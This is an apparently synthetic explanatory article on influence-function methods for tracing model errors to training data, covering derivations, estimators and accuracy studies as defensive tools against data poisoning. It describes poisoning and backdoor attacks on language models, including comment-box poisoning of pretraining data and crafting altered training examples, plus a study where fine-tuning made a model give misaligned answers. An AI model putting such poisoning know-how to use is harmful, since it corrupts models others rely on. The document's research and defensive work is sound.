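# Using training-data influence analysis to find and fix weaknesses that adversaries could exploit

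## What influence analysis measures and which attacks it bears on

Training-data influence analysis methods estimate how much each item in a machine-learning model's training data contributes to its decisions. They are also called data attribution or data valuation methods. If a spam filter discards a genuine invoice, for instance, influence analysis can rank the thousands of labelled emails used to train the filter by how much each contributed to the mistake. Statisticians built the first such tools in the 1970s to find single observations that distort a regression line. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks, and researchers now use versions of them on language models.

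Influence analysis matters for security because someone who can slip examples into the training data can change what the model learns. A defender can rank the training examples by their effect on a bad decision to choose which to inspect first, though attackers can run the same calculation. The ranking can also reveal faults that nobody planted, such as wrong labels or a model's reliance on the background of a photograph.

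### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Each training example is one item of data, such as an image with its label or a prompt with its response. The loss measures the model's error on one example. It is close to zero when the model gets the example right and grows as the error gets worse. Training searches for parameter values that minimise the average loss over all the training examples.

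The gradient of the loss on an example is a list with one number per parameter. It gives the direction in which changing the parameters raises that loss fastest, and how fast, so a training algorithm moves the parameters in the opposite direction. When training has reached a minimum, the gradients of individual examples are generally still nonzero, but their average is zero. Removing an example with a nonzero gradient makes the average of the rest nonzero.

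The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Even a small step in a direction of strong curvature makes the model noticeably worse on the rest of the data, while the parameters can move far in a direction of weak curvature without making it much worse.

### Two questions about a training example

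An analyst can ask how a model would behave if a given training example had been absent or slightly different. Leave-one-out retraining measures the effect of absence directly, by training again without the example and measuring the difference. Doing this for all n examples takes n + 1 training runs if training is deterministic, according to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022). But two training runs of a modern network on identical data can produce models that give different outputs for the same input, so a careful analyst would have to repeat each run and average the results.

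A training example's influence is the change in the model's behaviour on a given input that would result from removing or reweighting that example. Influence estimators approximate this change without retraining the model each time. The best-known estimator is the influence function.

Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over the n training examples, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise it. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight, $\epsilon$, and train again. The new parameters minimise

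$$R(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta).$$

At the new minimum the gradient of this sum is zero. Because $\epsilon$ is small, the new parameters lie close to the old ones, at a distance $\Delta$, and a straight-line expansion around $\hat\theta$ is good enough. The gradient of $R$ at $\hat\theta$ is zero, since $\hat\theta$ was already a minimum. Dropping the terms that are smaller still leaves

$$H\Delta + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

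where $H$ is the Hessian. That is the effect on the parameters. The effect on a test input follows from the chain rule: multiply the parameter change by the gradient of the test loss. Per unit of added weight, the loss on the test input changes by

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Each example starts with weight 1/n in the average, so removing one means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the predicted change in test loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$. The example was helpful for that input if removing it would raise the loss, and harmful if removing it would lower the loss. The sign convention differs between papers. Koh and Liang define the score for adding weight, whereas *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) defines it for taking weight away and so has no minus sign. A positive score therefore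 marks a harmful example in Koh and Liang and a helpful one in *Under the Influence*.

The second question, about an altered example, needs one more step. Replacing a training input $x$ with $x + \delta$ is the same as moving weight 1/n from the original example to the altered one, so the parameter change is 1/n times the difference between their two influences on the parameters. This works for replacements of any kind, including a swapped word or a corrected label. For small changes to a continuous input such as an image, the difference between the two gradients is itself roughly proportional to $\delta$, and the rate at which the test loss changes with the training input is

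$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The result has one number per pixel. Each says how much the loss on the test image would rise, after retraining, for a unit change in that pixel of the training image. (Koh and Liang omit the 1/n when they define this quantity and restore it when they compute it.)

The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, so that it has a single minimum, and that the parameters are at that minimum. Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks usually violate these assumptions because their loss surfaces have flat and downward-curving directions and developers rarely train them to convergence. Practitioners therefore modify the Hessian or use estimators that need less computation, but the accuracy of these methods varies considerably between settings.

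### What each factor does

The training gradient measures how strongly an example acts on the parameters. Koh and Liang show that in logistic regression, a simple two-class model, its size is proportional to the probability the model gives to the label other than the recorded one. That probability is 0.01 when the model gives the recorded label 99 per cent, and 0.9, ninety times as much, when it gives the recorded label only 10 per cent. So an outlier with a high loss can dominate the parameters, and mislabelled examples often stand out in an influence ranking. But according to Hammoudeh and Lowd, large networks can drive the loss close to zero on almost all their training data, even when the labels are random. Once a network has fitted a planted example that well, the example's gradient at the end of training can be small.

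The inverse Hessian adjusts an example's gradient for the rest of the data, magnifying it in directions that few other examples constrain and shrinking it in directions that many do. The test gradient then weights the resulting parameter changes by how much they matter for the input in question. An example can therefore move the model a long way and still have no influence on a particular prediction, if that prediction is insensitive to changes in that direction.

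Koh and Liang tested whether the formula needs all of its parts by removing some of them. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and recomputed the scores for a test image of a 7. Without the factor for training loss, the scores overstated the influence of many examples that the model already fitted well. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 was scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images overlap positively. With the full formula, many of the harmful examples were 7s drawn so differently from the test image that they made the model less likely to classify it as a 7. A search for the training images that looked most similar to the test image would have missed them.

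### An example with four numbers

The smallest useful model estimates a single number. Let the training data be 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let the loss on each value be half the squared difference between the value and the estimate. The estimate that minimises the average loss is the mean, 4. If the test value is 2, the estimate is off by 2, so the test loss is half of 4, which is 2.

The gradient of the loss on any value is the estimate minus the value, so the test gradient is 4 − 2 = 2 and the gradient for the training value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative is 1 everywhere, so the Hessian is 1. The influence of adding weight to the 10 is −(2 × 1 × −6) = 12. Removing the 10 changes its weight by −1/4, so the predicted change in test loss is 12 × −1/4 = −3. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives a new estimate of 2, which matches the test value, so the test loss actually falls from 2 to 0, a change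 of −2.

| Training value removed | Its gradient | Predicted change in test loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | +1.0 | +1.56 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.72 |
| 10 | −6 | −3.0 | −2.0 |

The prediction for the 10 is impossible because it would leave a test loss of −1, and half of a square cannot be negative. The formula follows a tangent, which keeps falling after the real curve has levelled out. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two such straight-line approximations, and both occur here. The first concerns the parameters. As the weight on the 10 falls, the estimate follows a curve from 4 down to 2, but the tangent at the starting point reaches only 2.5. The second concerns the test loss, which has a slope of 2 at the estimate 4 and flattens as the estimate nears 2. The first error makes the predicted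 effect too small, but the second more than offsets it, so the overall prediction is too large.

A single Newton step approximates the parameter part more closely than the influence function does. It uses the Hessian of the data that remains after the removal. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) compares the two methods. For a squared loss the Newton step is exact, and in this example it gives 2. However, it needs a new inverse Hessian for every removal, while the influence function can reuse one inverse for all of them.

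Most of the table's estimates are off by a third or more, but all four have the correct sign and they rank the examples correctly from most helpful to most harmful (1, 2, 3, 10). A defender can therefore use them to choose which example to inspect first.

The effect of removing a group of examples is harder to predict, because influence scores add up and real effects do not. The scores predict that removing both the 1 and the 10 will change the test loss by 1.5 − 3 = −1.5. Retraining without the 1 raises the loss by 2.5 and retraining without the 10 lowers it by 2, which would suggest a joint effect of +0.5, but retraining without both lowers it by 1.875. An attacker who plants examples usually plants several, so this affects everything a defender does with the scores.

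For the same numbers, the altered-input formula predicts that test loss will rise by 0.5 if the training value 10 becomes 11. The mean goes to 4.25 and the loss actually rises by 0.53. But moving any of the four values by one unit shifts the mean by the same 0.25. The 10 therefore doesn't stand out as the value an attacker could nudge to most effect, though it does stand out as the value to delete.

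### Origins in regression diagnostics

Mistyped and extreme observations troubled statisticians long before anyone planted them on purpose. A single observation can change a least-squares line without limit. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the method's breakdown point, the share of bad data it can withstand before the result becomes arbitrary, as zero. In the four-number example, changing the 10 to 1,000 raises the mean from 4 to 251.5 but leaves the median at 2.5. Estimators based on medians can tolerate bad data in up to half of the sample, and work on influence in the 1970s helped motivate research on such robust estimators.

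When Cook (1977) published *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, the usual check was to look for large residuals, the gaps between observed and fitted values. The paper showed why that is not enough. His measure, now known as Cook's distance, is how far the whole set of fitted coefficients moves when one observation is removed. It multiplies the squared standardised residual by a term for how much the observation's position among the input variables lets it affect the fit. An observation with a standardised residual of 1 can have the same influence as one with a residual above 5, if its position is unusual enough.

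Cook applied the measure to a data set on American employment from 1947 to 1962, with six economic variables. The standardised residual was largest for 1956, but deleting 1951 moved the coefficients most. That year had the largest product of the residual and position terms, though it ranked first on neither term alone. Cook remarked that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

The product has the same structure as the influence function. The residual corresponds to the training gradient, and the position term comes from the inverse of the matrix that serves as the Hessian in a least-squares problem. Related ideas include the infinitesimal jackknife, from 1972, and the influence curve of Frank Hampel's robust statistics, from 1974. Cook and Sanford Weisberg worked out the general theory in the early 1980s, on data sets sometimes as small as 24 observations. Koh and Liang mainly added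 a way to compute the inverse-Hessian product for models with far too many parameters to write out the matrix explicitly, along with a list of uses that included attacks.

### Attacks on the training data and attacks on the input

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples before or during training to change what the model learns. These added or altered examples are called poisoned examples. Sometimes the attacker wants to cause general damage, but more often they want to change the model's prediction for a particular input or set of inputs, called the attack target.

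The attacker must be able to get data into the training set, which can be surprisingly easy. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) note that ordinary computer security tries to keep outsiders out, whereas developers building data sets often accept data from them. An outsider can put corrupted files on the web and wait for a crawler to collect them. Users of a chatbot or a spam filter can feed it examples directly. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model, each participant controls its own data and the updates it sends. In one old attack on a spam filter, the attacker sent junk mail full of words from legitimate correspondence. Once those messages entered the training set with the label "spam", the filter became more likely to flag legitimate mail.

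In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of a language model's pretraining data an attacker could poison using only comment boxes. They simulated the process and posted nothing on live sites. Of about 182,000 crawled web pages, 3.4 per cent had a comment section. About 72 per cent of the inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those pages then passed the filters that developers use to clean their data. Overall, the attack would succeed on roughly 0.13 per cent of pages. Earlier research had found that about 250 documents are needed to plant a backdoor, and Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker could reach that number by trying between 100,000 and a million pages with automated posting. Such an attacker needs no access to the training code, the data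 set or the model. However, poisoned text that enters the training data won't necessarily have a lasting effect. When they trained models on text with planted brand preferences, later instruction tuning on clean data removed much of the preference, and more of it in larger models.

A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned training examples and shows only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. It requires more of the attacker, who must first get the poisoned examples into the training data and then, after deployment, get the trigger into an input.

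The other kind of attack uses adversarial inputs after training, when the model's parameters are fixed. The attacker alters an input, often too slightly for a person to see, so that the model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites stop signs that a vision system read as speed limit signs and people whose glasses led a system to misidentify them. The attacker needs control over the model's input and a way to find a change that works. An attacker who has the parameters can use gradients to find one. An attacker who doesn't can query the model, or prepare the input on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

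Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a defence against one kind of attack, whether on a model's inputs or on its training data, may do nothing against the other. Training on adversarial inputs can make a classifier's predictions more stable under small changes to each image without removing a backdoor. Filtering outliers from the training data can remove poison, but it doesn't establish how the trained model will respond to a doctored image.

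Influence analysis bears directly on poisoning because each poisoned example contributes a term to the training loss. That term has a gradient, so the removal formula can score the example's influence on any test input. If the model misclassifies an image, the defender can list the training examples that contributed most to the error, delete the suspects, retrain, and check whether the error goes away. The altered-input formula applies to the attacker's side, since it gives the change to a training example that would raise a chosen test loss fastest. Koh and Liang used it to alter training photographs of dogs and fish so that a network would misclassify other photographs. The main complication is that an attacker can plant many near-copies of the same example. If there are fifty, removing one leaves forty-nine in place, so even exact leave-one-out retraining would make each look almost harmless.

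An adversarial input is not in the training data, so there is nothing to delete. The attacker differentiates the loss with respect to the test input while holding the parameters fixed, and unlike influence analysis, this uses neither the Hessian nor any training example. Influence analysis can help only indirectly. A defender can treat the suspicious input as the test input and look for the training examples that support the model's answer, in the hope that their pattern differs from that of an ordinary input. The defender can also look for the training examples that led the model to rely on fragile features. Both approaches are reasonable, but as Zhao stresses, influence functions do not certify robustness. A certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size will alter the prediction, and even an accurate ranking of training examples cannot provide that proof.

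## Choosing and running an influence estimator

The influence function needs the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, that matrix has a billion billion entries, so nobody computes it and an analyst has to choose an approximation. Before that, the analyst must decide which behaviour to explain and how to express it as a number. Afterwards, the analyst chooses the checkpoints, layers and compression. Any of these decisions can change which training examples rank as most influential.

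### Turning a behaviour into a number

Gradient-based estimators explain a number, $\phi(\theta)$, that varies smoothly with the parameters. *Concept Influence* (2026) formally requires this smoothness and gives the summed loss on a set of test examples as one option for $\phi$.

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a dog as a fish. The analyst can use the loss on "dog" to find harmful training examples, which pushed the model away from that label, or the loss on "fish" to find helpful ones, which support that label. The two lists are the same if there are only two classes, but can differ if there are a hundred.

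Language models are harder because the loss on a whole answer also reflects its grammar, tone and topic, so training examples can rank high for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. To reduce this problem, Sindlinger and colleagues use pairs of sentences that differ only in the property under study, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They score each training example by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, so the effects of what the sentences share largely cancel.

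In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) needed a numerical measure of harmful advice. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions, had another language model score each answer's alignment from 0 to 9, and subtracted the question's average score. If the average was 5, answers that scored 2 and 8 would get weights of −3 and +3. The weighted sum of the answers' gradients then points towards what separates good answers from bad ones, and features common to all answers, such as being in English, tend to cancel out.

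### Influence functions with Hessian-vector products

Koh and Liang avoid computing the full inverse of the Hessian $H$ by changing the order of multiplication. They solve for $s = H^{-1}g_t$ once per test input, where $g_t$ is the test gradient, and then take the dot product of $s$ with the gradient $g_i$ of each training example $i$. Finding $s$ requires only products of the Hessian with a vector, and standard software can compute such a product for one example in about the time it takes to compute one gradient. Building and inverting the Hessian directly would take on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters.

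One way to find $s$ is the conjugate gradient method, which searches for the vector $v$ that minimises $\tfrac12 v^\top H v - g_t^\top v$. Each step needs a full pass over the training data. A faster stochastic method, LiSSA, samples one training example per step and updates

$$s_j = g_t + (I - H_j)\,s_{j-1},$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on the sampled example. With one parameter, a curvature of 0.5, a test gradient of 1 and no sampling noise, the successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which approach the right answer of 1/0.5 = 2. The series can diverge if the curvature is too large, so practitioners scale the loss down first. On 55,000 images of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang averaged ten repeats of 5,000 steps. That gave accurate scores for a logistic regression, although the method drew fewer samples than there were training examples.

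In a neural network, the solution fails because some directions have zero or negative curvature. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. A direction with curvature $c$ then gets the weight $1/(c+\lambda)$ instead of $1/c$. If $\lambda$ is much larger than almost all the curvatures, every direction gets nearly the same weight and the Hessian barely affects the ranking.

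### EK-FAC

Estimators for language models often replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the network's own curvature and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. For the usual losses, the remaining curvature is never negative. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses a damped Gauss-Newton matrix and approximates it with EK-FAC to make inverting it practical.

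EK-FAC treats each linear layer separately. A layer's gradient is a product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs, so the method stores two small matrices, one describing how the inputs vary together and one doing the same for the output gradients. It combines them to approximate the layer's curvature, and inverting the combination only requires inverting the two small matrices. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, as in the small version of the language model GPT-2, the full curvature matrix would have about 5.6 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have about 10 million in total.

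Fitting these matrices takes one pass over the training data, and a second pass corrects their scale in each direction. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement from the correction and used the simpler version, K-FAC. The method doesn't store training gradients, so it has to recompute them for new queries, which takes more computation than fitting the matrices.

### Using the training path or the last layer

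TracIn needs no Hessian. One step of gradient descent on example $i$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the parameters by $-\eta g_i$ and so changes the test loss by about $-\eta\, g_t \cdot g_i$. TracIn adds up the dot products over checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. This can help with a planted example whose gradient was large at an earlier checkpoint but has almost vanished by the end of training. Someone with only the finished model can compute only the last term of the sum, a method often called GradDot.

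Representer points use only the last layer. Suppose that layer is linear, with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared size of its weights, and that training has reached a minimum. Then the weights are a sum of contributions from the training examples, and the model's output for a test input is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, f_i^\top f_t, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial\,\text{output}_i},$$

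where $f_i$ and $f_t$ are the features that reach the last layer. Each term is one example's share of the output. The calculation is cheap, but it takes the features as given, so it misses any effect an example had on the earlier layers that produce them.

### Choosing layers and compressing gradients

An analyst who expects to run many queries would rather store the training gradients than recompute them each time. For a large model, the stored gradients have to be compressed, because each one has an entry for every model parameter.

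Using fewer layers reduces computation. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing gradients to see whether newly solved maths problems fell near the training documents. Using the last four blocks of the network gave an AUC of 0.684, where AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Two blocks gave 0.65, and six or eight added little. Stopping at four also gave a speed-up of about 92 per cent, because the backward pass could end early.

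The other way is random projection, which multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix. This produces much shorter vectors and roughly preserves dot products, so the influence formula still works on them. TRAK does this and averages over several models or checkpoints. LoGRA projects a layer's inputs and output gradients separately, which keeps the random matrices small.

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) adds two more compressions. First, it replaces each projected gradient, which is a grid of numbers, with the product of one column and one row, or a few of each. With one column and one row, a 32 × 32 grid takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. Second, it keeps only the $r$ strongest directions of curvature. If the training gradients have strength $\sigma_k$ in a kept direction $k$, that direction gets the weight $1/(\sigma_k^2+\lambda)$, and every remaining direction gets $1/\lambda$.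 The score is then a dot product of gradients, corrected for the directions that many training examples share.

The comparison on GPT-2 small, with about 233,000 training examples and 487 queries, shows the trade-offs of each choice. The accuracy column gives the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, a tester trains models on random subsets of the data and correlates their actual outputs with the estimator's predictions. A score of 1 means the predictions rank the subsets perfectly, and 0 means they give no information about the order.

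| Method | Accuracy | Storage | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA, large | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoGRA, medium | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, medium | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| GradDot | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

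GradDot and the large LoGRA run use projected gradients of the same size, so the gap between 0.058 and 0.312 suggests how much the curvature contributed here. The times exclude the initial pass that computes and stores the gradients.

Li, Le and colleagues also ran LoRIF on a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. LoRIF processed 1,000 queries in 223 seconds using 334 GiB of storage, while LoGRA took 1,088 seconds and used 1,815 GiB. Retraining was infeasible at that size, so they measured how much one extra training step on the top-ranked examples raised the probability of the model's answer. It rose by 0.26 per cent with LoRIF's examples and 0.18 per cent with LoGRA's.

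### Retraining on random subsets

An analyst who can run training many times doesn't need gradients. To build a datamodel, the analyst trains on many random subsets, records $\phi$ for each, and fits a linear regression with one variable per training example, marking whether that example was in the subset. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is example $i$'s score. If each example is included independently at random, an ordinary regression with enough runs gives the average marginal effect, which is the average change in $\phi$ when example $i$ joins a random subset.

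These scores depend on how large the subsets are. In the earlier example with training values 1, 2, 3 and 10 and a test value of 2, adding the 10 to the other three values raises the test loss by 2. The average rise is 5.1 when the 10 is added to each of the seven non-empty subsets of those three values, because the 10 has a larger effect when there are fewer other values.

Small subsets also help reveal the influence of planted near-copies, which leave-one-out retraining misses. If there are fifty copies and each subset keeps only 1 per cent of the data, the other forty-nine are all absent from about 61 per cent of the subsets, so the effect of a single copy can show. But a model trained on 1 per cent of the data may not behave much like the one under investigation.

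### Differentiating through training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence function exactly, without a Hessian. The method fixes the starting parameters and the data order, so the final model depends only on the weight given to each training example. It then works backwards through the saved training steps, applying the chain rule at each one and adding up how much each example in the batch affected $\phi$. One calculation yields predictions for the removal of any subset of the data (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026).

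For one test image on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, MAGIC took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, three to five times as long as training the model. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC has to start again for every query, while the total time for the other two stays roughly constant as queries are added. MAGIC also requires that small changes in the data weights have smooth effects on the result, which isn't true of many standard training procedures. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise finds that whether the scores are valid depends on the training recipe. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred ordinary training steps beforehand were enough to make the rest of training smooth, though the method then can't measure the influence of data used in those steps.

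The next table lists the main options. When $\phi$ is the test loss, a positive score means the example is helpful, except for representer points, where it means the example raises the output in question.

| Estimator | Score of example $i$ | Main cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function with Hessian-vector products | $g_t^\top (H+\lambda I)^{-1} g_i$ | One iterative solution per query, then one gradient per training example | Final parameters and training data |
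| EK-FAC | The same, with a factored Gauss-Newton matrix for $H$ | One or two passes to fit, then fresh training gradients for new queries | Final parameters and training data |
| TracIn | $\sum_k \eta_k\, g_t^{(k)} \cdot g_i^{(k)}$ over checkpoints $k$ | One gradient per example per checkpoint | Checkpoints, learning rates and training data |
| Representer points | $\alpha_i\, f_i^\top f_t$ | One forward pass per example | Features, and a last layer trained to a minimum with a weight penalty |
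| TRAK, LoGRA, LoRIF | The influence function on projected gradients | One gradient pass per model, then storage | Final parameters and training data; TRAK can use several models |
| Datamodels, average marginal effect | $-\beta_i$ | Many training runs, shared by all queries | Whole training pipeline |
| MAGIC | $-\partial\phi/\partial w_i$, for data weight $w_i$ | Three to five training runs per query | Whole training pipeline, with a fixed seed and a smooth procedure |

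### How closely the scores match retraining

Koh and Liang tested their method on a convolutional image classifier and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in test loss. This was encouraging because the network hadn't converged and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, but the test conditions were favourable. The network had only 2,616 parameters, the test covered only the 100 examples with the highest predicted influence on one misclassified image, and retraining started from the existing parameters instead of from scratch.

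*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) repeated the comparison on larger networks. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.87 for the small network and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.36 for the test image with the highest loss and 0.09 for an image with median loss. Even in the small network, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 between test images, and they were much lower for training examples at the 30th percentile than for the top-ranked ones.

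Basu and colleagues give several reasons. Curvature grew with network depth, so a straight-line approximation held over a shorter distance. LiSSA's error also grew with depth. Training without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the rank correlation in a tiny network from 0.97 to 0.51, although some larger networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs, correlations were below 0.15, but the reference was unreliable there too. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more passes with nothing removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

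### The argument that influence functions measure something else

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, reply that the scores are accurate estimates of something other than leave-one-out retraining. They divide the mismatch into five parts:

- **Starting point.** Retraining from scratch can end in a different minimum from retraining that starts at the existing parameters.
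- **Damping.** The added $\lambda$ acts as a penalty for moving away from the existing parameters.
- **Unfinished training.** If training stopped early, retraining also picks up the effect of training for longer.
- **Straight-line approximation.** The formula follows a tangent where the real response curves.
- **Approximate solution.** LiSSA and similar methods find $s$ only roughly.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch in every network they tried. Bae and colleagues therefore define a target that leaves those three out, the proximal Bregman response function. Let $\theta^s$ be the trained parameters, $f$ the model's output and $D_i$ a measure of how far its output on training example $i$ has moved. To remove example $z$, set $\epsilon = 1/n$ and find the parameters that minimise

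$$\frac1n\sum_{i} D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\, f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The middle term makes the model worse on $z$. The other two keep its other predictions and its parameters close to their original values. The result is roughly the existing model with $z$ unlearned. The table shows how strongly influence scores correlated with each version of "removal" on handwritten digits.

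| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from existing parameters | Bae and colleagues' target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each network had only about 20 random removals, so the low correlations are imprecise, but the contrast with the last column is large. A defender asking which examples support a prediction in the existing model can reasonably use the new target, but the first column is more relevant to one who plans to delete suspects and train again from scratch. Bae and colleagues also found that the straight-line error rose sharply as they removed more examples, which matters when the suspects come in groups.

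### Accuracy on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20 harmful examples mixed with about 230 harmless ones. They asked each model for something harmful and checked whether each method's top-ranked training example was one of the 20. For Llama 2, the three gradient-based methods succeeded 0.1, 0.3 and 7.3 per cent of the time. Comparing the model's internal representations of the test and training text succeeded 97.7 per cent of the time. The gradient-based methods did well when half the data was harmful and on a set of arithmetic problems, but badly on emotions and grammar.

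The first explanation Li, Zhao and colleagues give is damping. They trained only small add-on matrices, a common technique called LoRA, and argue that the Hessian then has very few directions with substantial curvature. Damping gives almost every direction the weight $1/\lambda$, which would explain why scores with and without the Hessian were so similar. They also found that accuracy was unstable during training, so it was unclear which checkpoint to use.

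Their most basic objection is that changes in parameters don't correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters equally far, by 0.13, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and 90.7 with the harmful data. This is a good argument against ranking examples by how far they move the parameters, but a weaker one against influence functions, which multiply the movement by the gradient of the behaviour and so can give very different scores to two movements of equal length.

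The success of representation similarity also needs careful interpretation. In the GPT-2 comparison above, the same kind of method scored 0.010 at predicting the effect of retraining. Li, Zhao and colleagues mostly counted an example as correct if it belonged to the same category as the test input, which favours methods based on resemblance. However, they also fine-tuned models on the selected examples, and those chosen by similarity gave better models on emotions and grammar. Similarity is therefore a useful first search that takes little compute when the bad training data probably looks like the bad output, but it offers little help when an attacker has made the two look different.

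Ilyas and Engstrom's results suggest that poor influence estimates come from the approximations used to compute them, not from the idea of influence itself. They fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B with LoRA and removed random sets of 1 per cent of the data. MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the baseline. These results hold for a fixed random seed, and MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the share of data removed grew towards 20 per cent.

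Methods that use less compute remain much less accurate on single examples. Li, Le and colleagues removed 50 examples one at a time from a set of 1,024 and retrained GPT-2 small with 50 seeds. LoRIF's scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, and LoGRA's had one of 0.36.

Scores of this quality can still be useful for choosing groups of training examples. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth of the data lowered the rate to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. Removing a random fifth made little difference. EK-FAC did only slightly better than cosine similarity between gradients, which ignores curvature. The scores worked best on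 the model used to compute them.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether highly ranked examples contain what the model needed to learn. They trained small language models with and without all the sentences that showed a given grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm that the model had learned it from those sentences. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact. An analyst therefore shouldn't discard a highly ranked example just because its connection to the query isn't obvious.

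### Signs of a bad estimate

LiSSA samples training examples at random and projection methods draw random matrices, so their influence rankings can change with the random seed. An analyst can check for this by repeating the calculation on the same model with new seeds. If the top-ranked examples change much, LiSSA needs more samples, or the projection method needs a larger projection.

Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the random seed used in training can significantly change an example's true influence, so an accurate estimator may rank examples differently for two models trained on the same data. That is acceptable when the aim is to explain one deployed model. A defender who intends to retrain needs scores averaged over several seeds, and several training runs to test them. Paulo and colleagues used twelve runs for each filtered data set.

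Another warning sign is that the same few examples top the list for every query, usually because their gradients are very large. The common fix is to divide each gradient by its length. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) does this to favour examples whose gradients point the same way as the query's. Renormalised influence and GAS, two methods for tracing poisoned examples, build on a similar step.

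Normalising can remove useful information, though. In the four-number example, every gradient would become plus or minus 1, and the scores would no longer show that the 10 matters most. A training example can also top many lists because it really affects many predictions, so the repeated examples are worth reading before normalising moves them down the lists.

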